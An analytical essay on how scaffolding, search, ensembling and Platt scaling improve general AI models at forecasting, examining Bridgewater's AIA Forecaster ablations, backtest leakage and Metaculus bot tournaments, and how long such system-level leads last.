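# Scaffolding, retrieval and ensembling: how systems built around general AI models gain a lead in one domain, and how long it lasts

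## Models, systems and the question of timing

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts, at least one of which is a trained AI model. The other parts may be a search engine, a program that runs code, more copies of the model, or a formula that adjusts the final answer. Engineers build such systems because these additions can make a general model much better at one task without changing the model. The gain may be temporary, since a later model may do as well without the added parts. The value of a temporary gain has become a question in AI safety because some of the tasks, such as foreseeing a crisis, negotiating an agreement, or checking that the parties keep it, might help people manage dangers that come from AI progress.

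Suppose someone asks a language model whether a central bank will cut its interest rate next month. With no tools, the model answers from its training data, which ended months ago. That data may cover the bank's habits but not last week's inflation figure, so the model might put the chance of a cut at 45%. With a search engine, the same model can find the inflation figure and the governor's latest speech, and its answer might rise to 70%. A second run might give 60%, because the model's output is partly random and the search may turn up different articles. Averaging ten runs gives a steadier number.

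*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) measured the benefit of averaging forecasts. Single forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using the Perplexity search service, had a Brier score of 0.152. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The mean of ten forecasts scored 0.142, an improvement of 6.6%. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%, and the squared error on that test fell by 76%.

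The usual definition of a compound AI system comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. It describes a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. The post's main argument for such systems is that on some tasks, better design improves results more than additional training does. In its hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of contest programming problems, and tripling the training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many candidate programs from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. The post also cites a real case, Google's contest-programming system AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidates for a problem, filtered and scored them, and matched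 the 85th percentile of human contestants. A new design also takes much less time to try than a new training run.

Their other arguments concern problems that a larger model would not fix. Training data is static, so current facts have to come from outside the model. Developers can more easily filter a model's output or attach citations than guarantee its behaviour through training. A model has one level of quality and one price, but a client with a legal question might happily pay a few dollars instead of a few cents for a better answer.

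### The four building blocks

Tools are programs that a model can call. For many tasks the most important is retrieval, which fetches documents or data when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. The simplest version runs one search and pastes in the results. In agentic search the model writes its own queries and refines them based on earlier results, which makes a large difference. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events to an AI agent in sequence, ran GPT-5.5 under four search conditions. With a single retrieval query, the model's forecasts scored far below zero on the Brier skill score, where zero means no better than a reference forecast. Search quality also matters. In *ForecastGym* (2026), changing only the search provider moved the Brier score of Google's Gemini by up to 0.043, while the four models in the benchmark differed by only 0.027. One weak provider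 caused most of the difference between providers, so the result is stronger evidence that bad search hurts forecasts than that search always matters more than the model.

A scaffold, or harness, is the code and prompts around a model that control what input it gets, which tools it may use and what happens to its output. Some scaffolds fix the order of steps in ordinary code, and others let the model pick the next step. Zaharia and colleagues mention a case in which the scaffold reversed a ranking. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini 83.7% when each had five worked examples in its prompt. Google's launch material reported 90.04% for the same Gemini model. Google sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question and took the most common one if enough agreed, and otherwise used an answer without written reasoning.

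An ensemble combines several answers, from one model or several, into one. For probabilities a plain average works well, and there is a mathematical reason. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance:

(p̄ − y)² = mean of (pᵢ − y)² − mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here the pᵢ are the individual forecasts, p̄ is their average and y is the outcome. Whenever the runs differ, the average forecast scores better than the runs do on average. The drop of 0.010 for GPT-5.1 implies that its runs scattered around their mean by roughly ten percentage points. If the runs are independent, averaging n of them achieves a share 1 − 1/n of the largest possible improvement, so ten runs already achieve nine tenths of it and further runs add little. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the runs share.

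Ensembles improve results far more when software can check the answers. A model that solves a given problem on 30% of its tries will succeed at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a reliable test can then identify the correct answer. If the 30% is instead an average across problems, with the model always solving the easy ones and never the hard ones, extra tries add nothing. Programmers can often test an answer immediately, but forecasters have to wait for the event.

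Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events that a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should occur. Engineers also use the word for the statistical correction that improves this agreement. According to Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, language models tend to hedge toward 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which replaces the forecast p with a new forecast q such that

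log(q / (1 − q)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Engineers fit a and b on past questions with known answers. With a = 2 and b = 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, and 90% becomes 99%. The correction adds no information about any particular question and, as long as a is positive, never changes which of two events looks more likely. It corrects only consistent bias in the probabilities, which knowledge alone does not fix. When *FutureSim* put each question to GPT-5.5 one day before the answer came out, the model got many more questions right, but its Brier skill score did not improve, because it distributed its probabilities badly over the possible outcomes.

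None of these techniques changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Retraining and fine-tuning (a shorter course of training on chosen examples) do change them, and both require access to the weights or the developer's cooperation. By contrast, anyone who can pay for access to a model can write a scaffold for it and later swap in a newer model. Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaCode 2, which the Berkeley definition covers, contains fine-tuned models as well as filters and scoring. Measuring what a system contributes therefore requires a baseline, which is the base model: the trained model inside the system, without the added tools, search or aggregation.

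### Why skills tend to arrive together

Forecasting systems are often built on models that people also use to write code, draft speeches or troubleshoot laboratory work, and models that do well at one of these tasks tend to do well at most of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score on that benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

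Principal component analysis can show how much a single number leaves out. An analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, puts the columns on a common scale, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the general capability factor. If ten benchmarks had nothing in common, it would account for about a tenth of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it accounts for about half in the data behind the index, with positive weights on every benchmark. The next component was of borderline significance, and the rest looked like noise.

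Other datasets give higher figures. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks are fairly similar, which leaves little room for a second dimension. Epoch's collection is broader and includes computer games, video questions and simulated office work, but Epoch had to estimate missing values. Half is probably the more cautious figure.

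Some of the correlation arises because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between two benchmarks at 0.73, and at 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. This would be a serious flaw in a comparison of this year's rival models, but it matters much less for the timing of skills, because the worry there is that later models are better at nearly everything.

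Dangerous skills also track general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed a general capability score for 26 chat models and compared it with their results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88. Newer evidence points the same way. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows scores on biosecurity-relevant tasks rising from one generation of models to the next, and describes a relationship between models' biological and cyber capabilities. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, had already remarked that trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio". Ren and colleagues found that calibration, however, followed general capability only weakly, which suggests that a forecasting system can improve calibration in ways that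 a bigger model would not automatically.

Skills that improve together can still improve at different rates. The second component in Epoch's data separates models that are good at long practical tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models at the practical end all come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. A dangerous skill can also improve suddenly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index of cyber benchmarks (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Krakauer suspects that specialisation is growing more generally. In his most recent period, the first component explains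 only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but that period contains four models, too few to confirm this.

Epoch gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Epoch leans slightly toward the contingent world because Claude's profile is uneven. If the abilities are separate, developers who want one skill to come before another can train for it directly, for example by making a model better at negotiating without also making it a better hacker. If one ability underlies both skills, training improves both, and developers can favour one mainly through what engineers build around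 the model.

In either case, a correlation does not show when each ability became useful. Each new model may be better than the last at both treaty verification and intrusion, even if models became good enough for practical use at one two years before the other. Epoch AI's scales for single domains cannot show which domain is improving faster, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

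### The case for accelerating chosen applications

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued that people who worry about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should speed up particular applications of AI instead of waiting for them to appear. They had in mind tools for forecasting and fact-checking, tools for negotiation and treaty verification, and tools against specific dangers, such as automated safety research or systems that screen for pandemic pathogens. They conceded that small groups could also use the negotiation and verification tools to gain and hold power.

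Their argument depends on the pace of AI progress. When capabilities change fast, something impossible can become routine within a few months. A modest push could make a protective tool arrive slightly before the danger it addresses instead of slightly after. In a footnote they add that the tool must also come early enough for people to build the things that depend on it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine moving a key application forward by decades, since markets will supply most valuable tools soon after they become feasible. But markets have gaps and take time to work. For the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications, they expect room for a few weeks or months of acceleration. For applications that are hard to envision or that few people have an incentive to fund, they think many months or even years may be possible. The methods they list are better data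 and benchmarks, scaffolding and other improvements after the main training, a larger share of computing power, and work on obstacles outside AI, such as poor interfaces and institutions that are not ready to adopt the tool. One advantage of accelerating an application is that a single group can usually do it alone, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes a consensus.

They acknowledge that the next generation of models may well make a given scaffold obsolete, but argue that building it could still be worthwhile if the improvement comes during a critical period, or if it helps produce something that lasts, such as data for training later models.

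Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the authors' own doubts. Commercial firms may already have taken the best opportunities. Otherwise, outside investment may only displace work that firms would have done anyway, and the market then returns to where it would have been. Automation may later make the same work trivially easy to repeat, or a new technology may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier generations of translation software. The authors reply that the market may need a year or two to adjust, and that one can choose applications it neglects, or work that machines will be slow to take over because it needs human input or biological experiments. They also advise shorter horizons, and they prefer curated datasets to scaffolding for a specific model, because datasets are more likely than scaffolding to remain useful when the model changes.

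Another concern is that work on a useful application might speed up AI as a whole and so bring the dangers closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect is very small for something like negotiation tools, but potentially serious for automating research.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that acceleration could matter. The estimates of weeks, months and years are judgements, and the paper does not measure how far any scaffold got ahead of the models of its day or how long its lead lasted. The general capability factor is a reason for caution, because a new model that makes a forecasting scaffold obsolete will probably be better at hacking too. The building blocks (search, repeated attempts and a test that picks the best one) are also as useful to an attacker as to a diplomat.

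So a real system counts as evidence for or against the proposal only if we know what the system added to its model and who else could have built it. Developers often release a new system together with a new model and report a single score for the pair, so measuring what the system added requires testing the base model on the same questions, preferably also removing the system's parts one at a time. Anyone with a credit card, including people with the opposite aims, can combine a commercial model with a commercial search service and average ten runs. A system that relied on private data, rare expertise or a very large budget would be harder to match.

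## Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, component by component

The AIA Forecaster adds search, averaging and a statistical correction to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. AIA Labs, the AI research group of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, developed it. The group's long-term goal, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, is an "artificial investor". In a technical report published in November 2025, Alur and colleagues compared the system with o3 on the same questions and ran it with parts removed or replaced, which gives some idea of what each part contributed.

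In 2024 Halawi and co-authors brought a language model close to the accuracy of a human crowd by combining news retrieval with structured reasoning. The same year, Schoenegger and co-authors pooled the forecasts of twelve models. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the pooled forecasts matched the accuracy of a crowd of 925 people to within statistical error.

### The pipeline

A run begins with a yes-or-no question and a date. One question was whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country. Ten agents, each running o3 with agentic search, work on the question without seeing one another's results. Each produces a probability and a written explanation of its reasoning.

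A supervisor agent then reads the ten accounts and looks for disagreements. Two agents may have used different base rates (how often such events happened in the past), or one may have stated a fact that another contradicts. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle these disagreements. It then gives a new probability and rates its confidence that the change goes in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system uses the new probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the plain average of the ten forecasts.

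The last step is Platt scaling, with a fixed at √3 and b at 0, which moves every probability away from 50%.

### Scores against o3 alone

The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets and from public data such as share prices. On these questions, o3 alone had a Brier score of 0.1221, and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076. The median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.1110. The difference between the system and the panel was not statistically significant. Live contests have since become close too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found professionals ahead of bots by an insignificant margin.

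Alur and colleagues also built a harder set from 322 liquid prediction markets on politics, economics and technology. They asked about each market on five dates, which made 1,610 questions. On this set, o3 scored 0.1324, the AIA Forecaster 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106. The system's gain over o3 was 5%, compared with 12% on ForecastBench.

Some of the 12% gain came from information that o3 may not have had. Alur and colleagues do not say whether o3 alone could search. It scored 0.1221, close to the 0.1230 that their own pipeline scored without search, which suggests that o3 could not search. Market prices may also have helped. On the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the headline result of 0.0753 matches a run in which the system received the current market price. Without the price, it scored 0.085. If every question counts equally, those 76 questions account for more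 than a third of the system's gain over o3 on the whole set.

### What each part added

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it matters. These are the main ones, all on the 498-question set:

| Part tested | Comparison | Brier score without | Brier score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No search, then agentic search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging | One forecast, then the mean of ten | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
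| Supervisor's searches | Supervisor that cannot search, then one that can | 0.1168 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | Uncorrected forecast, then corrected | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

These gains can't be added up, because the rows start from different baselines and partly overlap. For example, 0.1140 is the result of searching, the result of averaging and the starting point for Platt scaling. The gains total 0.0239, but the full system beat o3 by only 0.0145. Scores for the same baseline also vary, because o3's output is partly random. A single forecast without aggregation scored 0.1182 in the averaging test and 0.1199 in the supervisor test, so any gain of less than about 0.002 could easily be noise.

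**Search.** The evidence on search is clearer because Alur and colleagues varied both the provider and the method. In the simpler method, the model wrote three queries in advance and received the results as background reading. This scored 0.1217 with the weaker provider, hardly better than no search. Letting the agent choose its own follow-up queries improved the score to 0.1182. With the better provider, the two methods scored 0.1174 and 0.1140, and the best setup also used Bridgewater's own news collection. Earlier studies had found no benefit from search, and Alur and colleagues think poor search explains part of this. Another reason may be that the earlier systems often received market prices, which already reflect much of the news.

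**Averaging.** Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.1² = 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average forecast, 0.75, scores 0.25² = 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts, 0.15². If the event does not happen, the mean score is 0.585 and the average forecast scores 0.5625, so the improvement is the same.

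The measured gain from ten runs, 0.0042, implies that o3's forecasts typically differed from their mean by about seven percentage points. The median of the ten did about as well as the mean (0.1138 against 0.1140). On the liquid markets, most of the benefit came from the first five runs, as expected from the arithmetic.

**The supervisor.** Asking a language model to combine the forecasts can easily give a worse result than averaging them. A supervisor that read all ten but could not search scored 0.1168, against 0.1140 for the plain mean. Alur and colleagues concluded from its written reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that had to pick the best of the ten scored even worse, at 0.1191. In 7.2% of cases, its pick was no better than the three worst forecasts.

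The evidence for the supervisor, the most original part of the pipeline, is weaker than the evidence for any other part. The supervisor with search scored 0.1125, only 0.0015 better than the mean, and other results cast doubt on even that gain. Alur and colleagues describe the 0.1076 in their calibration test as Platt scaling applied to the mean of the forecasts, and the full system, which includes the supervisor, has the same score to four decimal places. On the liquid markets, a version of the pipeline without the supervisor scored 0.1242, slightly better than the full system's 0.1258. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found a similar supervisor worse than a simple mean, but the test was preliminary and the paper gives no figures for it.

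In a later paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, AIA Labs trained a small open-weight model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of logically related questions, such as who wins and by how much, and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score of GPT-5.1's single forecasts by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% when the lab trained the model without the written reasoning. Simply averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%, and the trained model was not significantly more accurate than that average.

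**Platt scaling.** A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, which converts back to a probability of about 0.81. This change reduces the squared error from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens, but increases it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it does not.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often such events occur. If an event has true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

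q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about q. Moving from 0.70 to 0.81 therefore helps if q is nearer to 0.81, that is, if the events to which o3 gives 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

Alur and colleagues found that o3 did hedge in this way. When they asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later, o3 worked out that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Platt scaling turns 97% into 99.8%. Most of the measured gain came from less certain forecasts, between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, which the correction moves much further.

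Bridgewater took √3 from earlier theoretical work. Fitting the value to the test questions would have given 2.27 and made the result look better than it was. Fitting the correction on an older set of questions and then applying it to ForecastBench gave a score of 0.1104, only about half as large an improvement.

The benefit also depends on the base model. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that this kind of recalibration improved the Brier score of tournament bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applied the √3 version to GPT-5.1 and made its score 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, after small gains with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The GPT-5.1 result is not quite comparable, because the correction there seems to have been applied to single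 forecasts. An average of ten forecasts is usually less extreme than its members, so it has more to gain from being moved away from 50%. Still, the correction can only help if the model hedges, and engineers have to check that again each time they change the model.

**The choice of model.** Alur and colleagues tested several models on the liquid markets, using the pipeline without its supervisor. GPT-4o scored 0.1485, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.1456, GPT-5 0.1412 and o3 0.1242 (lower is better). GPT-5 was newer than o3, but even with search, averaging and calibration it did worse than o3 alone, which scored 0.1324. So the scaffold could not make up for a model less suited to the task, and swapping in the latest model did not automatically improve the forecasts.

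### Useful even where it loses

On the liquid markets, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either. Alur and colleagues looked for the weights that gave the lowest Brier score. In the best blend, the system had a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). The blend scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the system.

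The reason is the same as for averaging runs. Let A be the system's Brier score, M the market's, and D the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the system has weight w, the blend scores

wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores, here about 0.116. The last term improves the blend's score when the system and the market disagree. For the blend to reach 0.106, D must be about 0.043, which means the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Adding a small amount of a worse forecast to a better one improves the score whenever D is larger than A − M, the gap in accuracy. Here that gap was only 0.015, well below D. A forecaster that was as accurate as the system but nearly always agreed with the market would have added almost nothing.

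On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the best blend of the system's forecasts and the market price gave the system 0.87 of the weight. Alur and colleagues concluded that the market price added nothing to the system's forecasts. This is less surprising given that the system's score on those questions matches its score from the run in which it had already seen the price.

The improvement on the liquid markets is modest, about 4%, and the confidence interval may be too narrow because five questions about one market are not independent tests. Blending also requires a busy market, which may not exist for many questions that matter to governments, such as whether a ceasefire will hold in a particular town. Alur and colleagues warn that scores obtained with the help of prices may not carry over to such questions.

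### Leakage in backtests

All of these scores come from backtests, in which Alur and colleagues asked the system about events that had already happened and tried to hide everything published after a chosen date. If later information leaks through, the system can look up the answer instead of forecasting it. Leaks through search would also exaggerate the system's lead over a base model that cannot search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists leakage and reliance on backtests among the main limits on what anyone can conclude about such systems.

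Search engines let users restrict results by date, but the filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues audited Google's filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), fetching about a hundred pages for each of 393 past forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages without changing the date. In other cases, the later information was in the material surrounding the article. For example, the page for a 2016 article, returned for a question about North Korean missiles, linked to news of a launch in December 2023.

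El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving an open-weight OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked badly. That improvement is larger than any Alur and colleagues report from their backtests, so even moderate leakage could account for the gains in their ablations.

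Later information can also reach a forecast through the model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that this data may cover events after the official training cutoff, and recommend leaving a gap of a few months after that date. Alur and colleagues give two cutoffs for o3, October 2023 and May 2024. If the later one is right, the gap before the ForecastBench questions of 21 July 2024 was only seven weeks. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a model to ignore later information does not help, because models cannot reliably separate it from what dates from before the cutoff.

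The selection of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. The liquid-market set has a similar weakness because it contains only markets that had resolved by 23 May 2025. A question of the form "will this happen by December?" could enter only if something settled it early, usually the event itself. A forecaster who noticed this could gain by saying yes more often, though Alur and colleagues did not tell the system when the markets had resolved.

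Alur and colleagues tried to measure how often search results leaked information from after the cutoff date. A language model judged 4,411 search responses and flagged those that seemed to contain such information, and people checked 502 responses by hand. One response, to a query about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024, included the July 2025 price, which the search service had taken from a live display on the page. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked.

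The true leak rate was probably higher. The judge flagged 16% of the hand-checked responses but only 5% of the full set, and the estimate doesn't adjust for this. Among the 421 hand-checked responses that the judge passed as clean, people found 9 leaks. At that rate, the full set would contain about 89 missed leaks, not the 26 that Alur and colleagues assumed, and the overall leak rate would be around 3%.

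A 1.65% leak rate among search results can affect a much larger share of questions. If each of ten agents made three searches and leaks occurred at random, even that rate would affect about 39% of questions. Leaks tend to cluster on certain topics, which lowers that number, but it is probably still far above 1.65%. When the pipeline ran on a different model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, it scored 0.1076 on the liquid markets, better than the market price. Alur and colleagues then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the score as a "mirage".

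They made two checks on the ForecastBench results, using a version of the system without the supervisor or Platt scaling. When they removed everything the judge had flagged, the Brier score changed from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, it rose to 0.1166. Both changes are tiny, which suggests that the leaks the judge found had little effect on the score. Neither check covers leaks the judge missed, and in the second check a question with a single decisive leak would have kept its forecast.

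### The live test

A test on events that have not happened yet avoids all of these problems. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, Alur and colleagues drew 250 questions at random from open prediction markets and ran the system with and without search. It had no access to market prices in either case. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those 64, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, and the market price scored 0.1111.

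The effect of search is far too large to be chance. Without search, the system did much worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, which is possible only by making confident mistakes. Its knowledge was more than a year old, and the latest news often decides the answer for markets about to close. Search also helped many times more in the live test than in the ForecastBench backtest, so leakage cannot be the whole reason it helps. On 1,750 markets still open, search also brought forecasts closer to the market price, reducing the mean squared difference from 0.0910 to 0.0522.

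As Alur and colleagues acknowledge, 64 questions are too few to show that the system beats the market. The difference in score was 0.011. If the two forecasts typically differ by about 20 percentage points, as they seem to have done in the other tests, the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of very roughly 0.14 across questions. Over 64 questions, that gives a standard error of about 0.018, which is larger than the difference in score. Reliably detecting a true advantage of this size would take something like a thousand independent questions.

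The 64 markets also all closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, so they provide little evidence about questions forecast several months ahead, where news is less decisive. No superforecasters answered the same questions. Alur and colleagues switched off only search in the live test, so the evidence that the supervisor and Platt scaling help this system comes from backtests alone.

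## Metaculus tournaments: how much a forecasting system adds to its model

Since 2024, Metaculus has run live contests that are much larger than the AIA Forecaster's test on 64 markets. Each season, AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer several hundred questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no answers can leak. Elaborate and very simple bots answer the same questions, and the gap between their scores measures what the extra engineering adds. From one season's results, Metaculus (2026) estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. This is an estimate of the system-level lead, which is how much earlier a system reaches a level of performance than base models do unaided.

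### Format and scoring

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each searched for news, forecast five times and submitted an aggregate of the five. These in-house bots differed mainly in their model and stayed the same all season.

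Outside developers entered the other 111 bots, which they could build however they liked and improve during the season. According to Metaculus, the winning bot from the second quarter of 2025 wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, searched the web in six or seven steps, and then ran five forecasts on three models.

Ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform answered 99 of the spring questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

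A peer score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the average of the same quantity for the other entrants. If a bot gives 80% to an event that happens, and the others typically gave 70%, it scores 100 × ln(0.80/0.70), or about 13 points. One point therefore means giving the actual outcome a probability roughly 1% higher than the others did, for example 60.6% instead of 60%.

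### The simple bots lose ground

The in-house bots did surprisingly well at first. The table shows the best in-house bot's rank each season, and how a team of the ten best bots of any kind scored against the team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Best simple bot | Bot team against professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
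| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 | −20.03 (−28.63 to −11.41) |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |

The field grew, so the ranks alone exaggerate the decline. 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both just outside the top tenth. The number of outside bots that beat the best simple bot is more informative. It rose from one of 54 in Q2 2025 to 17 of 111 in spring 2026.

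The Metaculus tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025 give little evidence of how much a good scaffold would have added to the best model, because they mostly compared simple bots on the best model with more elaborate bots on weaker ones. Wilson and Bash, who ran the analysis for Metaculus, noted after the first quarter that most entrants had avoided o1, the OpenAI reasoning model inside the winning simple bot, because it was expensive. The same thing happened with o3 the next quarter. Wilson and Bash still concluded from the first quarter that the base model was the most important factor and that extra prompting and infrastructure brought marginal gains, and for a long time Metaculus took the simple bots' success as evidence that scaffolding hardly mattered.

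By fall 2025 developers had taken the advice, and 34 of the 39 who answered a survey were using a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Metaculus says that differences in scaffolding began to separate the entrants only then, and its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* gives the same explanation. This makes sense statistically, because when nearly everyone has a similar model, the remaining differences must come from something else, even if the scaffolds are no better than before.

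Metaculus also believes that newer models have become better at using a scaffold. That would matter more, because scaffolds would then gain value as models improve. The rankings alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. A proper test would compare the same elaborate scaffold with a simple one on both an old model and a new one.

In spring 2026 the simple bots may also have used weaker models. The best of them used GPT-5.1 for the whole season. Of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered that season's survey, nine used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. The simple bot's older model may therefore explain part of its fall to 18th. However, newer models did not always forecast better. The in-house bot with GPT-5.2 scored slightly below the one with GPT-5.1.

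Metaculus's older in-house bot, a simple system using GPT-4o, shows how quickly a model can fall behind. It came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025, and then 82nd of 96. Metaculus treats it as a rough control because its design barely changed while its competitors adopted better models.

### Where nine months comes from

In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Metaculus puts the rate at which simple bots improve, as new models come out, at about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the gain by the rate gives the lead:

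5 / 0.9 ≈ 6 months, and 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12 months

The middle of the range is 8 points, or about nine months. According to Metaculus' research summary, *FutureEval* (2026), scaffolding adds this much only when it is built on the right model.

The calculation uses these five bots because they won, and winners tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. In spring 2026, the 95% intervals around the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of a little over two points. If thirty equally skilled bots had entered with errors of that size, luck alone would have raised the average of the best five by about three points. Real bots differ in skill, so luck probably accounts for less. But subtracting even two or three points from the middle of the range would reduce nine months to about six.

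The estimate also applies only to the best scaffolds. In spring 2026, 94 of the 111 outside bots finished behind the best simple bot. Some used cheaper models, and some missed questions, which lowers a bot's rank because Metaculus ranks bots by total points. Still, most developers who built their own system would have done better by copying the 30-line prompt and paying for a good model.

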